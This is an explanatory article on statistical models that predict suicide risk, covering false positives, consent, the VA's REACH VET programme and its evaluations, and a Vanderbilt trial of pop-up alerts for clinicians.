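# Acting on opaque predictions of psychiatric risk that patients never asked for

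## How a psychiatric risk score is made and why most flags are wrong

Psychiatric risk prediction uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to attempt suicide, die by suicide or develop a mental illness within a set time. Hospitals, health insurers, schools, social networks and chatbot companies run these models on medical records or on what people write and do online. The person often did not ask for the prediction and may not know it exists.

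The case for predicting psychiatric risk starts from missed chances to prevent suicide. In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024 and an estimated 2.2 million adults attempted it, according to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) notes that between half and four fifths of people who die by suicide had contact with the health system in the year before. The case against depends on how often the models pick out the wrong people, what then happens to those people, and whether a hospital or company may make such a prediction without asking the person.

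### From a medical record to a phone call

Barry, a 69-year-old Vietnam veteran who had attempted suicide twice, learned at a clinic in the Bronx that a model had flagged him as being at high risk of suicide. His story comes from *Can an algorithm prevent suicide*, a 2020 Deccan Herald article about a programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. He told the reporter that he disliked the idea of a computer list but would accept it if it brought him more support.

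That conversation began with a model that combined 61 facts from Barry's medical records, including some that few doctors would think of, such as arthritis and the use of statins. The model produced a risk score, a number for how likely suicide was within a set time. The programme had set its threshold, the score above which it acts, to catch the top 0.1% of patients, and Barry's score was above it. This put a flag, a mark for high risk, next to his name on the screen of a coordinator at his clinic. In this programme the coordinator phones to arrange an appointment, and a doctor then explains the flag and makes sure the patient has a safety plan.

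Programmes differ mostly in the later steps. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) studied two American health systems that piloted the same model. Kaiser Permanente Washington flagged the top 5% of patients by risk score among those with an upcoming appointment at one mental health clinic, and the flag prompted clinicians to ask a standard set of questions about suicide. HealthPartners, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, ran the model monthly on members of a case management programme, and case managers phoned the top 2.5%.

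### How a model learns from past records

*Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, an overview, describes how Gregory Simon and colleagues built the model behind both pilots. They took nearly 20 million visits by 3 million patients between 2009 and mid-2015. For each visit, they gathered the patient's age, sex and neighbourhood income from the records, along with diagnoses, drugs, suicide attempts and hospital stays from up to five years before. They found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicide deaths in the 90 days after the visits.

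Because the visits lay in the past, the researchers knew how each one had turned out. Training means searching for the weights that best reproduce those known outcomes. Simon's team used logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a fact about the patient (for example, 1 for a past attempt and 0 for none) and each b is that fact's weight. The team added a penalty on the size of the weights, which drops uninformative facts by setting their weights to zero. To score a new patient, the computer puts that patient's facts into the finished formula.

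A model has to be tested on records it was not trained on. Peña-Gómez and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the records of 32,661 psychiatric patients at a hospital in Catalonia and tested them on the rest. They also removed a variable that counted suicide attempts in the previous 30 days, because it would have revealed the outcome the models were meant to predict.

A score depends as much on the outcome it predicts as on the facts it uses. The Catalan researchers combined 2,604 people who had a recorded suicide attempt and 160 who died by suicide into a single outcome. Female sex was one of the strongest predictors of that outcome. But American men die by suicide about four times as often as American women, according to *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. A doctor who read the Catalan score as the risk of death could easily underestimate men's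 risk.

### Asking a patient and inferring from records

With a screening questionnaire, by contrast, patients can see what a question is for and can refuse to answer it or answer falsely. The PHQ-9, a common depression form, asks whether the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm in the past two weeks.

Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) estimate in *Suicide risk assessment* that 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them to others. The cohort study *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* cites research in which 33 to 50% of patients had denied such thoughts before an attempt or death. This is the best argument for inferring risk, since a model does not need an answer from the patient. Kaiser's pilot encouraged clinicians to ask flagged patients about suicide even when the form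 showed no suicidal thoughts.

The same feature troubles critics because it makes a person's decision to keep quiet matter much less. Records also leave out things the patient knows. The people Yarborough and colleagues interviewed named several, including family history and what it is like to live with long-term pain.

### What is hidden, and what nobody asked for

A prediction can be opaque in three ways, one of which is that the person it concerns does not know about it. By design, patients in both pilots were not told that a model had flagged them. Because most were unaware of the flag, the interviewers could not ask what being flagged had felt like.

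The method behind a risk score may be secret. In 2018 the legal scholar Mason Marks made this complaint about Facebook, which scanned posts for signs of suicidal thoughts. His *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* contrasts hospital research, which goes through ethics review and is published in journals, with company systems, which are protected as trade secrets.

Nobody may be able to say why a model gave a particular score. An analyst can list the weight a logistic regression gives each fact, but a model that adds up hundreds of decision trees has no such list, so researchers estimate how far each fact pushed the score up or down. Peña-Gómez and colleagues did this and found that the use of corticosteroids strongly affected the score. A doctor who has this explanation still does not know what is wrong in the patient's life.

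Barry's doctor told him about his flag, so the prediction was not hidden from him, though the article calls such algorithms black boxes that give no rationale.

Being scored and being contacted are separate things, and a person may have asked for neither. A hospital can score a patient for years without getting in touch. HealthPartners phoned people who did not know that a score had prompted the call. Contact that a health service starts because of a flag is called outreach.

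Of the 62 patients in the interview study, 42 reacted well to the idea of scoring, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. Outreach was acceptable to 50. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had invited 146 people, and 22 of the 62 came from a system that had not yet started using a model. Approving of scoring in an interview is also different from agreeing to it beforehand. In Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, researchers read young patients a story in which a model flags an adolescent, without the adolescent's knowledge, at an appointment about something else. The participants saw some promise in such tools but were concerned about informed consent and autonomy.

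### How to tell whether a model is any good

Six terms are needed to judge a model:

- The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group that the model scores.
- Sensitivity is the share of people who go on to have the outcome whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people who do not have the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. A flagged person who does not is a false positive.
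- AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration is whether predicted risks match observed rates. Of people given a risk of 3%, about 3 in 100 should have the outcome.

The first four fit together in one formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

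The numerator is the share of the whole group that the model flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake. When the outcome is rare, nearly everyone in the group is a person who won't have it, so even a small error rate among these people produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones.

This example applies a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% to two groups. Those figures are close to the averages that *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found in cohort studies.

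| | Suicide within a year, 100,000 adults | Repeat self-harm within a year, 1,000 people leaving hospital after self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 14 | 160 |
| Of these, flagged | 7 | 80 |
| Of these, missed | 7 | 80 |
| False positives | about 5,000 | 42 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.14% | 66% |

The model is the same in both columns, and a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by ten (50% divided by 5%). When the outcome is very rare, the odds are still low after a flag.

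Both base rates roughly match current figures. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives 14.4 deaths per 100,000 people for 2024, and the provisional number of deaths for 2025 is almost the same. But that rate includes children. Among adults who are not veterans, the rate was 16.9 in 2023, according to Army Times' *Veteran suicide rate slightly increased, latest report finds* (2026). Using 17 deaths per 100,000 instead of 14 raises the positive predictive value to 0.17%.

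The 16% for repeated self-harm comes from an older review, and newer studies report both higher and lower rates. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues, 2026) found 17.3% among Swedes aged 10 to 24. An Irish study, *Discharged from the emergency department following hospital-presented self-harm*, found a repeat after 20.9% of episodes, while *Repeat self-harm hospitalizations in Canada*, which counted only new hospital stays, found 9.3%. For repeat rates from 9.3% to 20.9%, the model's positive predictive value ranges from about 51% to 73%.

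Whether a flag is probably wrong depends on the group and the outcome being predicted. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) found in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* that about 1.6% of people treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within 12 months. If the model predicts death in that group instead of repetition, its positive predictive value drops to 14%.

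A shorter prediction window also produces more false positives per correct prediction, because fewer people die in a week than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for people leaving psychiatric hospitals, assuming a somewhat weaker test, and estimated about 77 false positives per correct prediction over a year and about 660 over a week. A doctor on duty usually cares about the shorter window.

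Moving the threshold does not solve this problem. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports that, over 180 days, flagging the 5% of patients with the highest scores caught 45% of those who died, and 1.6% of the flags were right. Flagging the top 20% caught about 91%, but 0.8% of the flags were right. In practice, staff time may determine the threshold. The review *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* suggests setting it by the number of alerts that clinicians can keep up with.

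AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it does not show how many flags are wrong. The best Catalan model had a near-perfect AUC of 0.96, but 42% of its flags were false positives in a group where 8.5% of patients had the outcome. With the same sensitivity and specificity at the base rate of the general population, about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

It is also unclear how much accuracy a hospital gains by using a model nobody can explain. In Catalonia logistic regression reached only 0.84, but *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which drew on some 25 million American visits, found that more complex models did no better than simpler ones.

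A false positive doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake. If a model gives 100 people a 3% risk of attempting suicide and three of them do, its estimate was accurate, even though 97 of the 100 are false positives. Supporters can therefore say that a flag is only a statement about risk, like a high cholesterol reading, and several of the interviewed patients saw it that way. This defence works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates, and calibration takes care. The Catalan team trained its model on a sample in which one patient in three had the outcome, compared with one in twelve in the hospital. Scores from such a model are far too high until someone rescales them.

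### What a false positive costs

Whether 5,000 false positives are too many depends on what happens to those 5,000 people. In the general-population example, there are about 714 false positives for every correct flag, so acting on the flags does more good than harm only if acting on a false positive does less than 1/714 as much harm as acting on a correct flag does good. In the self-harm example, acting on a false positive could do nearly twice as much harm as acting on a correct flag does good, and acting on the flags would still do more good than harm overall. Both comparisons assume that acting on a correct flag helps the patient. Ronald Kessler, a health policy professor at Harvard, told the Deccan Herald that the models predict who is at highest risk but not who is most likely to benefit from help.

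Asking a patient about suicide takes a doctor a few minutes, and a review that Yarborough and colleagues cite found that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts and does not seem to cause them.

A phone call burdens patients more because they didn't ask for it. Few of the HealthPartners patients recalled being anxious about the call, and none said it had damaged the relationship, but at least 14 of the 20 already knew their case manager. Patients might react worse to a call from a stranger.

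A flag may prompt a wellness check, in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe. Thirteen of the 62 interviewed patients feared that a flag would lead to coercion or legal trouble, and some of them had already had police at the door or been held in hospital. One said their first thought would be "what are you going to do to me?" Such fear can also keep people from telling their doctors things, which leaves the model with less complete records.

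Involuntary admission takes away a person's liberty. It may prevent a suicide in the short term, but Marks points out that people are at high risk shortly after they leave hospital, so detaining the wrong person could create the danger the flag was meant to prevent. Teismann and colleagues warn that even without admission, a high-risk label can lead a clinic to postpone trauma treatment or restrict a patient's movements. They add that people below the threshold are harmed too, because services typically do little for a patient with a low score. In both columns of the table, half of the people who went on to have the outcome were below the threshold.

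## The US veterans' programme that scores every patient

The programme that flagged Barry is REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run it nationwide since 2017 and had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Supporters point to a drop in recorded suicide attempts among flagged veterans. Critics say that VA has found no drop in suicide deaths, and that until 2025 the model did not account for sexual trauma suffered during military service.

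### From health records to a phone call

VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on the model in 2013. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, a VA researcher who helped build the programme, describes the first version. The team took the patients who died by suicide in each month from 2009 to 2011, added 1% of those who survived the month, and fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables to part of this sample. In the rest of the sample, the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate.

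Running 381 variables every month was too much for VA's computers, so Ronald Kessler of Harvard helped cut the list to 61. He used a penalised regression, as Gregory Simon's team did. Kessler says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that accuracy rises as variables are added, levels off and then falls. A model with too many variables starts to fit the quirks of old records.

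*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists all 61 variables used to score patients. They include suicide attempts in the past 1, 6 and 18 months, homelessness, depression, lupus, several sedatives, emergency visits, age, sex, race and region. VA cautions that a variable missing from the list may still be a risk factor. The method is designed to find the smallest set of variables that predicts well, so it can drop one that overlaps with others.

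Each month the programme works like this:

1. VA staff run the model on the records of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years, about 6.3 million people.
2. The computer ranks the patients at each facility and lists the top 0.1%. In June 2021 this produced between 16 and 46 names at each of the seven facilities GAO studied.
3. A coordinator at the facility opens the list, chooses a clinician for each veteran and notifies that clinician. The coordinator has a week to do this.
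4. The clinician reads the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or a specialist the veteran ought to see.
5. The clinician contacts the veteran, explains the raised statistical risk, discusses extra care and writes a note in the record. VA allows another week for steps 4 and 5.

The threshold for flagging a patient is a rank within their facility, so it does not correspond to a fixed level of risk. Every hospital flags the same share of its patients, even if those patients are unusually ill, and a patient flagged at one hospital may not be flagged at another with the same score.

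### What the veteran hears

VA requires clinicians to tell patients about the flag, unlike the two pilots in Washington and Minnesota. Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the calls have no script. He expected clinicians to tell veterans they had been "identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", offer resources and ask for their views.

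The programme does not require staff to ask veterans for consent to the scoring or the call, or to explain which facts raised the score. Veterans below the threshold hear nothing about their scores.

Staff do not reach every flagged veteran. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that staff reached 32% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 61% in December 2018. McCarthy's later figures imply about 88% by September 2021. Coordinators told Government Executive on background that large caseloads and small teams make it hard to pursue veterans who do not respond.

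Under VA's guidelines, clinicians also ask flagged veterans directly about suicidal thoughts. A veteran who reports an intention to die and cannot stay safe will typically go to a psychiatric hospital. The score can therefore lead to a hospital stay, though not on its own.

### Who is on the list

VA clinicians could already put a suicide warning on a patient's record. GAO compared those warnings with the model's flags from February 2017 to June 2021. The model flagged 98,814 veterans, and 76% of them had no earlier warning from a clinician. VA takes this as evidence that the model finds people clinicians miss.

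Only 6% of the veterans received a clinician's warning after the model flagged them, and about 70% had none at any point in the period. Clinicians may have looked at these veterans and disagreed with the model, or extra care may have made a warning unnecessary. GAO's figures cannot separate these explanations.

Officials at all seven facilities also told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans, because those veterans were in care. VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mainly pick out people who already receive VA's most intensive mental health treatment. Veterans the model had flagged before received 72% of flags, and more than 1,400 veterans received over 20 flags each. Clinicians do not have to phone a veteran again after every flag.

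One official did say the flag provided new information about one group, newly diagnosed cancer patients who had no contact with mental health services. The model had flagged them because of their many hospital visits. VA has proposed a pilot of outreach to high-risk patients who are disengaging from care.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, tested the 61-variable model on five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 VA patients died by suicide, and 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 flagged. The positive predictive value over 30 days was therefore 0.054%, and the sensitivity was 1.9%. Even if all 179 had been among the flagged patients, the positive predictive value would have been under 3%.

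The model does much better on an outcome it was not trained to predict. Within 30 days, 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it, about 170 times the rate among everyone else. This is probably the best argument for the programme's accuracy. For most of the other flagged patients, a false positive means a review of their records and a phone call. But 85.5% of the attempts and deaths were among patients the model had not flagged.

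Questionnaires miss many people too. According to McCarthy, 72% of suicides in the VA's data were among patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9.

### The fall in recorded attempts

VA launched the programme everywhere at about the same time, so there were no hospitals without it to compare against. Comparing veterans before and after they were flagged would be misleading because of regression to the mean. Recent suicide attempts and hospital stays raise the score, so the model flags people after a bad spell, when many would improve with or without help.

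McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by using a triple-difference design with 173,313 veterans. They measured the change from the six months before a flag to the six months after it, then subtracted the change among veterans just below the threshold, in the next 0.2% of scores. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, calculated the same difference for that period and subtracted it as well.

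This is the calculation for the share of veterans with a recorded suicide attempt, in percentage points and before adjustment for age and sex:

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–18) | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −2 |

Veterans in the top tier improved by 7 points in the years when they received no phone calls, so a simple before-and-after study would have wrongly attributed the full 10-point improvement to the programme.

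After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to −0.03. This is a difference between proportions, so it means a reduction of 5 percentage points, or about 2,000 fewer veterans with a recorded attempt among the 40,816 flagged. The paper calls it a 5% reduction in probability, which could be misread as a cut of one-twentieth. The unadjusted estimate would mean about 800 fewer veterans. The groups differed little in age and sex, so it is odd that adjusting for these more than doubles the effect, and the smaller number is safer to rely on.

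The programme also seems to have changed care. A safety plan is a list of coping steps that a veteran and a clinician write together. Among flagged veterans without a recent plan, 16.8% got a new one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the programme. After adjustment, the programme's estimated effect was an increase of 8 percentage points. Flagged veterans also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

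One weakness of the design is that it assumes the gap between the two tiers would have changed as it did in 2014 and 2015 if the programme had not existed. For attempts, small differences in trend remained even before anyone had a flag. VA staff carried out the evaluation, and VA classed it as programme evaluation, so it needed neither ethics review nor consent. Staff who watch flagged patients more closely may also record attempts that they would otherwise have missed, in which case the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

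### No measurable fall in deaths

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on suicide deaths within six months, but they had the cause of death for only some of the veterans. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to 24 months and the sample to 266,246 observations, again using the tier just below the threshold as the control group.

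Before the programme, veterans in the top tier died by suicide within six months at 1.40 times the rate of those in the tier below (the reported hazard ratio). With the programme, the ratio was 1.65, which is 1.18 times as high. A programme that prevented deaths should narrow the gap, giving a figure below 1 instead of 1.18.

| Follow-up | Observations | Suicides | Ratio before programme | Ratio with programme | Programme's hazard ratio (95% interval) |
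|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 266,246 | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) |
| 12 months | 247,481 | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) |
| 24 months | 178,048 | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |

All three intervals include 1, so the study found no association between the programme and suicide deaths. It also found no association with deaths from all causes.

Suicide is rare even among these patients, whose scores were all in the top 0.3%. There were 566 suicides in 266,246 observations, or about 2 per 1,000 over six months. That is roughly 12 times the rate among all VA patients.

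Because suicide is rare, the study has low statistical power and could easily miss a real effect. Among the 30,288 flagged veterans in the 2021 analysis of deaths, 84 died by suicide within six months. If the programme had prevented one suicide in ten, there would have been about 93 without it, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by nine. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months. About 4,100 veterans a month entered the two tiers in 2017 and 2018, and at that pace, reaching 1.4 million would take more than 25 years.

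Despite the low power, the 12-month result is evidence against the programme preventing a large share of deaths in the first year, because the interval includes a fall of at most 6%. The 24-month interval is compatible with a fall of nearly a third.

Dent and colleagues suggest that attempts may have fallen while deaths stayed the same because the programme works less well for some patients, such as men. People who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and physically sicker than people who survive an attempt. *SAFEGUARD*, a paper on a US Army prediction project, suggests another explanation, which is that REACH VET offers a broad mix of help to a broad group. The Army project instead builds separate models for different points in a military career, each with its own treatment. The study design may also account for part of the fall in recorded attempts.

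David Shulkin, who introduced the programme and later ran the department, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving lives, but neither evaluation supports that. He also cited clinicians' accounts of their calls, including one in which a veteran asked, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?" A call like that can be worth making even if it doesn't change the death rate.

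### Race, sex and military sexual trauma

In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* that the model favoured white men. Race and sex were among its 61 variables, and one variable applied only to divorced men and another only to widowed men. The model did not include military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, although both are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell VA clinicians that they experienced sexual trauma in the military.

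The criticism was sharper because the suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the rise among men. Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, had already objected in March to the model using men as its baseline, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The group's legislative director, Joy Ilem, argued that VA's own researchers had found different risk factors in women and men.

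Miller defended the model, saying the team had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and that it was not among the most powerful predictors. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. VA officials also pointed out that the suicide rate was still considerably higher among men.

Later data partly support him. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,842 patients who died by suicide with 14,042 living patients matched by facility and by percentile of the REACH VET score. Women made up 4.2% of those who died and 7.7% of the living. Women therefore died by suicide less often than men with similar scores, so the model seems, if anything, to have overstated women's risk of death relative to men's. Recorded military sexual trauma was also less common among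 those who died (4.4% against 6.2%), though these figures combine women and men.

Adding plausible risk factors does not always help, either. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that extra predictors, such as family discord and severe pain, made the results slightly worse for veterans in contact with the courts or prisons, another high-risk group whose circumstances the model does not take into account.

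But Miller's defence holds only if deaths are the right outcome to predict. The programme's only measured success is in reducing suicide attempts, and in the Catalan hospital data, being female was one of the strongest predictors of an outcome that consisted mostly of attempts. So when the model is trained on deaths, most of the help that may prevent attempts goes to men. Harris and colleagues suggest training the model on attempts and deaths together, which might move more women above the threshold.

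Whether the model is racially fair depends on which kind of fairness matters. Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, studied 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018. In the month before death, 10.1% of the white patients had scores in the top 1%, compared with 5.9% of the Black patients, so by this measure the model overlooks Black veterans more often than white veterans. But Black patients were 5.4% of those who died in the matched comparison and 11.7% of the living, so a Black patient was less likely to die by suicide than a white patient with the same score.

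Both findings can be true because the suicide rate is lower among Black patients. When groups have different base rates, a model with a single threshold generally cannot have both equal sensitivity and equally reliable scores across them. With race removed, the model will probably flag more of the Black veterans who go on to die, but it will also produce more false positives among Black veterans.

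In September 2024 Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill that would have given VA 60 days to add military sexual trauma and partner violence to the model. VA told The Markup that it was already working on an update and was also considering pregnancy and endometriosis as factors (*Bill Would Force V.A. to Overhaul Suicide Prevention Algorithm*, 2024).

### REACH VET 2.0 and Congress

VA switched to the new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and leaves out race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the model's developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and about 650 predictors, including facts about the area where a veteran lives.

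The new model is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Unlike the old regression, an ensemble usually has no list of weights, so clinicians will have a harder time finding reasons for a score.

According to the Oak Ridge summary, the new model identifies cases better, concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no figures for any of these, such as sensitivity or positive predictive value, so the size of the gain is unclear. More complex models don't always predict better, as the study of 25 million American visits showed. Even a large gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the calls prevent deaths, and both of VA's evaluations concern the old model.

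Congress has nonetheless encouraged VA to go further. The funding law for fiscal 2026, signed in November 2025, urges the department to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide and sets aside $698 million for suicide prevention as a whole. At a hearing in September 2025, VA's chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, told Congress that REACH VET improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts. His statement fairly describes the 2021 evaluation but omits the finding on deaths that VA's own researchers had published two months earlier. VA's 2024 inventory listed three other AI tools for suicide prevention, one of which searches clinicians' notes on patients with post-traumatic stress disorder for signs of suicidal thoughts.

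### Veterans who died without a flag

Most VA patients who die by suicide score well below the programme's threshold. In the study by Levis and colleagues, 90.6% of those who died had scores outside the top 1% in the month before death, and the programme acts only on the top 0.1%. Patients in the lower three-quarters of scores accounted for 45.9% of the deaths.

These patients were more often married, older than 75 or Black, and they had more physical illness and fewer psychiatric diagnoses. They also used mental health services less and had more gaps in their records. A model that relies on diagnoses, prescriptions and visits has little information about a patient who rarely sees a psychiatrist. Among patients who died, 1.8% of those aged 75 or over had been in the top 1%, compared with 13.1% of those aged 18 to 34.

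Clinicians' notes may improve the predictions. Dimambro and colleagues trained models on the text of notes written between 5 and 30 days before death. The gains were small, and largest for patients with low and moderate scores.

Lowering the threshold would reach more of these veterans but would be very expensive. VA's researchers calculated in 2015 that the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 24% of suicides over a year. That group would number about 314,000 people, 50 times as many as VA now flags each month. Kessler told Government Executive that VA could instead apply a different model to recently hospitalised patients and, for the same money and effort, reach three times as many of those who will die.

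VA's 2018 suicide prevention strategy acknowledged, in GAO's summary, that outreach based on risk scores, as in REACH VET, helps relatively small numbers of people and cannot significantly reduce the overall suicide rate. VA's 2026 annual report shows the rate falling among veterans enrolled in its health care and rising among those who are not, according to FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026). REACH VET can explain very little of that difference, because the patients it flags account for only 2 to 3% of suicides among VA patients, by Kessler's estimate.

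The model also cannot score people who have no contact with VA. Of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022, 49.6% had used neither its health care nor its benefits.

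## A Vanderbilt trial of pop-up alerts for doctors

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville randomised whether doctors saw a pop-up alert or a small icon, whereas the evaluators of REACH VET had to find a comparison group after the programme had started. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) describe what was, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of a suicide prevention system driven by a risk model. Doctors who got the pop-up asked about suicide far more often than those who got the icon. The trial provides much less evidence on whether patients were safer.

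### How VSAIL scores a patient

The Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL) estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within 30 days. It runs when a patient checks in, using up to five years of the electronic health record. Its inputs are age, sex, race, diagnoses in broad categories, drugs by class, the number of past hospital, emergency and day-surgery visits, and a deprivation index for the patient's zip code. The patient answers no questions, and the model does not use the free text of doctors' notes.

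VSAIL is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. To build each tree, the computer draws a random sample of past patients and finds the yes-or-no question about their records that best separates those who attempted suicide from those who did not. It then splits each of the two groups again in the same way, considering only a few randomly chosen facts each time. This randomness makes the trees different, and the forest averages their predictions. A forest can detect combinations, such as a drug that matters only alongside a certain diagnosis, which a logistic regression misses unless someone adds them by hand. Although a doctor could follow one tree like a flow chart, nobody can follow a whole forest that draws on more than 800 predictors.

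Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk*, report that the training data contained 3,250 patients with a confirmed suicide attempt and 12,695 with none, so one in five had attempted suicide. Among the hospital visits they studied, about one in 590 was followed by an attempt within 30 days. As with the Catalan model, this difference inflates the raw scores.

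The team ran the model silently on live records for ten months before showing scores to any doctor. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) covered 77,973 emergency, inpatient and day-surgery patients. The AUC for suicide attempts was 0.80 across the hospital but only 0.54 in psychiatric settings, barely better than guessing. Patients there tend to share the risk factors the model relies on, and staff are already treating them for suicidal thoughts.

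The 2% threshold also came from this test. In settings that did not question every patient about suicide, an attempt followed 29 of the 6,517 predictions of 2% or more, or 0.45%. In the group with scores near zero, an attempt followed 2 of 23,589 predictions. The rate in the top group was about 50 times higher, so the model ranked patients well, but its predictions for that group were far too high.

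Walsh's team argued that the false positives were tolerable. In the highest-risk group, one flag in 271 preceded an attempt, and the team compared this with cholesterol screening, where doctors must screen 418 people to prevent one cardiac death. The comparison favors the model because the cholesterol figure includes the effect of treatment. The 271 is the number of flags for each attempt that happens, and nobody knows how many of those attempts a flag would prevent.

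### A pop-up or an icon

The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in three neurology clinics, which treated movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and problems of memory and behaviour. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of the clinics asked every patient about suicide. Of 7,732 visits, 596 (by 561 patients) had a score of 2% or more.

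The computer randomly assigned each of these visits one of two alerts. One was a pop-up window that the doctor had to deal with before continuing. The other was a line reading "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient summary panel, and hovering over it opened the same window. Neurologists helped design both. The 71 clinicians who took part included 26 resident physicians, 5 psychologists and 3 genetic counsellors.

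| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Icon (307 visits) | Same clinics a year earlier, no alert (832 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | no data |
| Notes record an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The paper describes an 18-fold higher rate of decisions to assess, but that figure is an odds ratio. Doctors with a pop-up chose to assess about 11 times as often. The 42% is based on clicks. In 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians clicked to say they would assess the patient, the notes have no record of an assessment. Some of these clinicians probably asked and did not write it down, so the true share is between 22% and 42%.

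Doctors with the icon recorded fewer assessments than the same clinics had a year earlier with no alert, but the two figures may not be comparable. The trial's count for each group matches the number of documented assessments that followed a click, while the earlier figure came from a search of all notes for phrases such as a denial of suicidal thoughts. The trial may therefore have missed doctors who ignored the icon but asked out of habit. If so, the rise from 8% to 22% understates the pop-up's effect.

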